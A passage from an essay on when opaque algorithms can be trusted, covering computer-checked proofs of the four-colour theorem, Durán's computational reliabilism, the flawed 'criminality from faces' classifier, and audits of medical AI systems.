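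### A proof that nobody could survey

Mathematicians faced a similar problem decades earlier. In 1852, Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that people could read in full, but nobody found the mistake in it for ten years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using computer programs to check about a billion cases. They later acknowledged that these computations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally accepted.

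The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no person could survey such a proof, and that mathematicians who accepted it were relying partly on experience of how computers behave, much as scientists rely on experiments. Secco and Pereira (2017) describe how the dispute came to involve Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments. Zach (2005), in *Four Color Theorem Verified in Coq*, links Tymoczko's article to a new version of the proof by Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft.

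Gonthier wrote out the entire argument, including the computer's part, for Coq, a program that checks every logical step. He writes in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that readers don't need to review about 60,000 lines of the proof, because Coq does that. They still have to trust Coq, the software that compiled it, the operating system and the processor, but these are general tools that people test on many other jobs.

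The part of a checker that has to be right can also be very small. *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* gives the example of HOL Light, whose core has fewer than 500 lines of code, short enough for people to check by hand.

### When moving the doubt counts as progress

Gonthier moved the doubt from a billion cases that nobody could check to a 500-line program that people have read, which is an improvement. Durán and Jongsma could call this displacement, but their regress argument assumes that, for all the auditor knows, the second algorithm is as opaque as the first. That assumption fails here because people have read the program.

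Small size alone isn't enough, since Kempe's flawed proof was short and people still believed it for years. A general checker has the further advantage that others use it on unrelated theorems, which might reveal a mistake. The probes and autoencoders that auditors use on language models lack both advantages. They are themselves trained networks, often made for one model, and people can't check them by reading their weights. An auditor who relies on one has made progress only to the extent that tests support it.

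Gross and colleagues wrote their theorems in ordinary mathematical prose and only sketched some of the proofs. The theorems are about exact numbers, but the calculations use computer arithmetic, which rounds them. They expect existing methods to close this gap but left that for future work. An auditor would therefore have to trust their code and their written mathematics. That requires much less trust than relying on an unexplained network, but more than Gonthier asks of his readers.

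### Whether the proved property is the one people care about

A valid proof can establish the wrong thing. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier recalls that his project began in 2000 with a proof that part of an earlier program for the four-colour theorem met its specification. He then had to ask whether the specification itself was correct, which led him to formalise the whole theorem. To check that the first complete version really proved the four-colour theorem, a sceptic would have had to work through about 5,000 lines of technical definitions. The final version needs only about 140 lines.

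The task of finding the largest of four numbers can be specified in one sentence, but nobody can write a comparable definition of melanoma in terms of pixels. An auditor could prove that a classifier is accurate on a set of labelled photographs, but running it would be an easier way to find out. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* aims for a similar proof, that a model performs well on its training data. Such a proof would be a good test of how well researchers understand the model, but it would give a user little new reason to trust it. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) describes the more ambitious aim of proving things about models "that we care about knowing".

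A network with a guaranteed average accuracy of 99.9% could still have a backdoor that affects one input in a million. The proofs by Gross and colleagues divide the inputs into cases and certify each case separately. No backdoor can cause a wrong answer in a certified case, and an auditor can see which cases remain uncertified.

Some of the claims in the earlier audits are precise enough to prove. For Rotterdam's welfare model, an auditor could try to prove that changing only a person's recorded gender never changes the score by more than a given amount. A proof would cover every combination of the other 314 variables, which Lighthouse could never have tested. But like Burrell's weight for "Nigeria", it would show only a direct effect, in this case that of recorded gender, and the model could still treat women unfairly through other variables.

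## Trusting a system without opening it: the face classifier and computational reliabilism

Nobody can yet prove much about a network large enough to read medical images, so a physician who uses one needs some other reason to believe its results. Durán and Jongsma think she can have such a reason without looking inside the network. They defend *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018).

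Computational reliabilism extends process reliabilism to algorithms. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism in 1979, according to which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table, even if she knows nothing about the retina.

### Dosing chemotherapy with a black box

Durán and Jongsma imagine an opaque system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses for different types of cancer. The staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Formanek had expressed the underlying idea as a comparison of probabilities:

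P(next results trustworthy, given a reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy, given an unreliable system whose first results were good by luck)

Suppose two programs each get their first five doses right. One is right 95% of the time, and the other picks at random from four possible doses, so its next dose has a 25% chance of being right. Their records look the same, so the staff need more evidence to tell which program they have. With a longer record, the staff could soon identify the guesser, but a program that is right 80% of the time would get five doses in a row right about one time in three.

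The inequality doesn't specify how often a reliable system must be right. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, requires true outputs "most of the time". A program that got one chemotherapy dose in five badly wrong would meet that standard, but no hospital should use it.

Durán and Formanek proposed four *reliability indicators*, or kinds of evidence that a system is reliable. The dose-AI examples in this table are illustrations.

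| Indicator | What people check | Example for dose-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether results match known solutions and experimental data | Compare its doses with standard calculations and with patients' outcomes |
| Robustness analysis | Whether a result reflects core features of the model or an artefact of it | Vary a simplifying assumption and see whether the dose jumps |
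| History of successful and unsuccessful implementations | Whether the methods used have worked before | Find out how similar dosing software has performed |
| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists endorse the system and its results | Ask oncologists to review unusual doses |

Durán and Jongsma put most weight on expert knowledge, because specialists often have the final say in medicine. They also point out that Durán and Formanek were writing about simulations, so medical AI needs some of the indicators adjusted and new ones added.

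A system's history of failures also matters. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, operators could not interpret its cryptic error messages, and no backup mechanism prevented the overdoses. These are all indicators of unreliability, and a hospital could have discovered some of them without reading any code.

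### Technical, scientific and social evidence

In the 2025 chapter, Durán extends the view to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types. *Technical performance* covers accuracy and error rates, as well as how developers collect data and test the system on unfamiliar cases. *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns whether the algorithm draws on accepted concepts, theories and expertise. *Social construction of reliability* is how scientists and others debate the results, try to replicate them, and accept or reject them.

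Durán argues that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, even when combined with scientific practice. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that links diseases, genes and drugs in a graph. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted this concern, and later laboratory tests supported their original proposal. BenevolentAI had a sound scientific basis from the start, but scientists still needed a public debate to establish which patients could safely take the drug.

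### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán contrasts this with a classifier that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) answers their critics and reproduces the original paper. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or scars. They found the 1,126 photographs of non-criminals on the internet. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the authorities had published, and a city police department supplied the photographs of the rest. Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face and upper neck, converted them to greyscale and evened out their brightness.

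They tried four kinds of classifier. The best, a neural network designed for images, had an AUROC of 0.9540 and classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly.

Durán reports the AUROC and mistakenly takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank criminals above non-criminals, while accuracy also depends on the threshold for labeling someone a criminal. Suppose two criminals score 0.4 and 0.3, and two non-criminals score 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. But if the threshold is 0.5, the classifier labels all four non-criminal and its accuracy is 50%.

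An accuracy of 89.51% means about 195 wrong answers out of 1,856, roughly twice as many as Durán's reading implies. A program that called everybody non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time, because 61% of the sample were non-criminals.

To check that the classifiers had not just fitted quirks of a small sample, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and repeated the experiments. Average accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. This figure is an average over the experiments, although Durán presents it as the network's result. Wu and Zhang also kept the design of an existing network, AlexNet, and retrained its weights, although Durán writes that they modified the architecture. Neither error affects the philosophical argument much.

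### Durán's argument against looking inside

Durán accepts that the network did well technically but denies that anyone is justified in believing its verdicts. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted accurately while misrepresenting how the planets move, and developers can raise a system's accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. Durán thinks opening the network wouldn't help. Someone could identify the functions that led to a verdict, but using them to justify it would be circular.

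Durán argues that external standards do reveal the problem. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, yet the network had no connection with criminology, psychology or social research. It only picked out facial traits from selected photographs, which Durán calls "just a bunch of data analysis". The network therefore had good technical indicators but lacked those of scientific practice.

The face classifier case shows that a high AUROC doesn't justify belief, but it doesn't test what Wu and Zhang could have learned by looking inside the network. Anyone can calculate the AUROC from the scores and the correct labels without opening the network, yet Durán treats it as something Wu and Zhang learned from the network's inner functions. Durán himself later counts predictive accuracy as technical performance, which is an external indicator.

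The charge of circularity also applies only to someone who treats the network's functions as proof of their own soundness. An inspector would need to look inside a skin-lesion classifier, or run tests, to learn that it relied on rulers. She would then need medical knowledge to see that this was a reason to reject it, because rulers have nothing to do with cancer. Durán does say that his example is meant only to contrast the two approaches, not to support conclusions about their value.

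### Where the photographs came from

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) traces such results to the photographs. In Wu and Zhang's data, the criminals' pictures came from the police and the non-criminals' from the internet, so any consistent difference between the two sources would match the label perfectly.

Bowyer and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every criminal wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one. A classifier could learn to recognise the hats and score 100% without learning anything about crime. Wu and Zhang's random-label test would not expose this. Random labels are unrelated to both the hats and the faces, so accuracy would fall to about 50% whichever the classifier relied on.

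To show how easily this happens, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on police mugshots and an ordinary collection of face photographs. It distinguished the two with 95.86% accuracy. They then tested it on 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a criminal conviction. The classifier classified 63% of these people as criminals.

This classifier was Wu and Zhang's own, and they had taken more trouble to make their photographs alike. They had added visible noise to mask the traces of particular cameras, and their network still classified 76.88% of the photographs correctly. But noise doesn't remove facial expressions. Wu and Zhang say the criminals' photographs were ordinary government identity portraits, while organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites, where employees have a reason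 to look friendly.

Wu and Zhang's own measurements fit this explanation. In their table of averages, the angle between two lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth is about 23% smaller for criminals. Their text gives 19.6%, apparently because they swapped this figure with the one for the curvature of the upper lip. A slight smile widens the mouth, which increases the angle. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling but not for fainter expressions, and that their Chinese colleagues saw the non-criminals only as somewhat more relaxed. They also admitted that they could not control for social class and expected accuracy to drop if they did.

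Nobody had to open the network to get this evidence, which came from the origin of the photographs, measurements of the faces, and a test of another classifier on new pictures. This supports Durán's preference for external evidence, but the evidence here is more specific than the complaint that the network has no link to criminology. That complaint gives a reason to distrust the network, but the origin of the photographs suggests what the network had learned instead.

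Inspecting the network might have led to the same conclusion. In a footnote, Durán concedes that a defender of post hoc explanations could argue that the network ignored scientifically relevant features, and so have grounds for claims about justification. Bowyer and colleagues similarly suggest that if someone could ask such an algorithm for its reasons, the nonsensical answers would ideally alert its creator to the flaw. Durán's concession is significant because it means that looking inside a system can help show whether a belief is justified. But inspection might not have been enough here, because a heatmap that highlighted the mouth would not show whether the network was responding to a smile or to the shape of the lips. Someone would still have to edit the photographs and test the network again.

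Bowyer and colleagues suggest more convincing data, such as photographs of identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, but they think the project would still fail. They imagine photographs of a man taken before he ever thinks of a crime, while he is planning it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release, and ask which should be labelled "criminal". We cannot answer this from the classifier's accuracy, because the accuracy depends on the labels. Durán's demand for a connection with established science is well suited to such a problem.

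The same demand is a problem for medical AI. A skin-lesion classifier also learns from photographs and labels, and its developers needn't build any theory of cancer into it. Durán allows for such systems if the relevant experts assess their outputs afterwards. Pathologists can do this with biopsies, but no comparable test exists for criminality.

### When a factory closes

Even a system that has passed every test can become unreliable later. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) describe an algorithm that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so the algorithm correctly leans towards a serious diagnosis when their scans are unclear. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still makes the same adjustment. Some patients have unnecessary surgery, and nobody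 notices, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour it is hard to tell whether it would have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised controlled trials, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, could reveal the overtreatment.

In their response to commentators, Durán and Jongsma don't discuss the factory, but randomised trials could be added to their open list of indicators. Durán's later chapter also accepts that an algorithm may be only "locally" reliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, sold well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán says that if failures continue, the algorithm no longer counts as reliable.

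This reply is reasonable, but relying on trials is slow. A trial that ended before the factory closed would have favoured the algorithm, and a later one would have detected the harm only after some patients had suffered it. Someone who knew that the algorithm used postcodes could have asked for a new test on the day the factory closed. Inspection can therefore help reliabilists see which changes in the world might make a system unreliable.

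### Reliable over which cases?

Following the philosopher William Alston, Durán calls an instrument reliable if it *would* usually do well over "an appropriate range of cases". This definition doesn't rest on past results alone. But it is hard to decide which range is appropriate, and whether Wu and Zhang's network counts as reliable depends heavily on that choice.

To calm their critics, Wu and Zhang calculated the chance that a man their network flags is really a criminal. They assumed that 0.36% of the population are criminals, and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else:

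(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%

They presented this as a reason neither to fear the technology nor to use it in practice. The same assumptions give very different answers about how reliable the network is.

| Cases counted | Share of correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Photographs in the study | 89.51% |
| All men in the assumed population | about 93% |
| Only men whom the network calls non-criminal | about 99.96% |
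| Only men whom the network calls criminal | about 4.4% |

Across all men, the network's outputs are true most of the time, so it meets Durán's definition. But almost everyone it called a criminal would be innocent, and a program that called everyone innocent would be correct more often, 99.64% of the time. Wu and Zhang's network therefore fails on technical grounds too, at least for the verdicts that matter most, and this can be shown without any expertise in criminology.

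Judging reliability only by cases that resemble the one at hand requires knowing which similarities matter. Suppose a physician wants to know how often the skin-lesion classifier is right about photographs like her patient's. If the classifier responds to rulers, photographs with and without rulers belong in separate groups, but she won't think to separate them unless someone has discovered that rulers affect the result.

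Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a more extreme example. Researchers designed a small, colourful patch that anyone could print and place in a scene, and image classifiers then labelled the whole scene a toaster. If the range includes photographs with the patch, the classifiers are unreliable. Before the researchers designed the patch, nobody would have known to include such photographs.

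### Someone to answer for the result

Koskinen mainly objects that reliability isn't enough for trust. She discusses a view, widely held among philosophers who study how scientists depend on one another, that scientists have to trust their colleagues because they constantly use results they lack the expertise to check. Trust in this sense goes beyond reliance, because a colleague can betray it by being careless or dishonest, while a machine can only fail to do what we relied on it to do.

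According to this view, a scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand because she can trust somebody who does. Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement because nobody fully understands how the system works. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for it, including for any value judgements its results reflect. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe current scientific practice well, but objects that they don't distinguish trust from reliance or discuss who is responsible.

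Durán and Jongsma have a partial answer. They note that physicians operate MRI scanners they cannot fully explain, and are still responsible for mistakes. Koskinen could reply that the engineers who designed the scanner can explain it. In their response to commentators, Durán and Jongsma add that a physician's responsibility includes preventing harm. She should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good, and notice if her own skills are declining.

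A person can be held to those duties, and a hospital can answer for its decision to buy dose-AI and for the tests it ran first. Koskinen's objection therefore does little to show that relying on dose-AI is unjustified. But if dose-AI gives a patient a harmful dose, there may still be nobody who can explain why.

### Reasons for the patient

A patient may want reasons even if nothing goes wrong. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and hopes to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. An algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that combines how long and how well patients live, recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. Her physician would have chosen chemotherapy, but he follows the algorithm because studies show that it produces better results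 on average than physicians alone.

Muralidharan and colleagues grant that the algorithm may be reliable, but object that Alice can't tell whether its recommendation suits her priorities. She might agree to palliative care if chemotherapy would cause her severe pain or wouldn't keep her alive for six months, but otherwise she might refuse it. Véliz and colleagues similarly worry that an opaque recommendation can hide judgements about matters such as pain and length of life.

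Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. If an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection, one physician may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because of the side effects. Both may be putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma blame the threat to patients' autonomy on a lack of choice rather than on opacity, so they want systems to rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects from the system or the physician.

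A ranking alone would not help Alice, because she couldn't see from it why palliative care came first. She needs to know how long she would probably live with each treatment and how much she would suffer. A system could provide reliable estimates of both while remaining a black box, and an audit of its neurons might not give her anything she could use. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that algorithmic transparency supplies the wrong kind of information, and they propose systems that model values explicitly. Their objection to simply following a reliable system is therefore not an argument for opening it.

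### Who vouches for the indicators

Durán and Jongsma rejected interpretable predictors because these only move the doubt to another algorithm. Their own indicators raise a similar question, since a hospital that trusts dose-AI because it passed validation must also trust the validation data and the people who collected it. Durán and Formanek recognised this and, in a passage quoted by Koskinen, required a "retrospective reliability chain", in which the sources of evidence for reliability are themselves reliable.

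A reliabilist can reply that no one has to prove the chain link by link. By Durán's definition, a belief is justified if the algorithm that produced it is in fact reliable, just as good eyesight can justify a belief before anyone has tested the eyes. This stops the regress, but it doesn't help a hospital deciding whether to buy dose-AI, because the hospital needs to find out whether the system is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on Durán and Formanek's view, argues that those with a stake in such a system, including the public, must justify their readiness to believe its results rather than simply assume they are correct, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences.

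So doubt does move from the algorithm to the evidence for it and the people who certify it. Whether this is an improvement depends on how easily others can check that evidence and those people's judgment. A pharmacist can recalculate a sample of doses, and a second hospital can repeat a comparison with patients' outcomes. It is harder to check whether experts were right to endorse a system, or whether a scientific community accepted it for good reasons.

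Peer review can approve a flawed study, as it did in research on "criminal" faces. A later classifier by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reportedly had 97% accuracy, but all its "criminal" photographs came from one source and all the others from different sources. Bowyer and colleagues learned while their own article was under review that Hashemi and Hall had agreed with the journal to retract the paper. The scientific community corrected the mistake only after publication, so anyone who had relied on publication as an indicator of reliability in the meantime would have been misled.

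Critics could spot the problem because the paper described where its photographs came from. Wu and Zhang's critics had less information, because the police had supplied more than half of the criminals' photographs under a confidentiality agreement. Computational reliabilism requires openness about the data and the tests, though it may not require anyone to see inside the network. People outside the project otherwise have to take the indicators on trust.

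### Audits as indicators

Audits can provide evidence of reliability. A behavioural audit that compares dose-AI's doses with patients' outcomes is a form of validation. A code audit can contribute to verification, and might have caught some of the faults in Therac-25. A functional audit can show whether a trained network uses features that specialists consider relevant, which bears on what Durán calls scientific practice. This may be hard to establish in any other way, because the network learned from examples and nobody wrote the relevant concepts into it.

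An audit used this way only has to be reliable on a particular question, and researchers can measure that reliability by planting flaws and checking how often auditors find them. As in the Rotterdam case, finding a serious defect would usually count for more than finding none.

Durán discusses a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) in which accuracy and scientific understanding seemed to conflict. A model that predicted the risk of pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as low-risk, and this was statistically correct. But physicians expected a risk based on the same standard of care for everyone, while the data reflected the different care that patients had received. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this misunderstanding, but a physician who can see that a model treats asthma as a sign of low risk has an obvious reason to question it.

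Durán gives no general ranking for conflicting indicators and says that their weight depends on the context. Suppose dose-AI is very accurate, but a functional audit finds that it uses the referring clinic's name. The name may stand in for how ill the clinic's patients usually are, which would explain the accuracy. The hospital can change the name in a patient's record and see whether the dose changes. If it does, the good results from existing clinics are no reason to trust the doses for patients from a new one.
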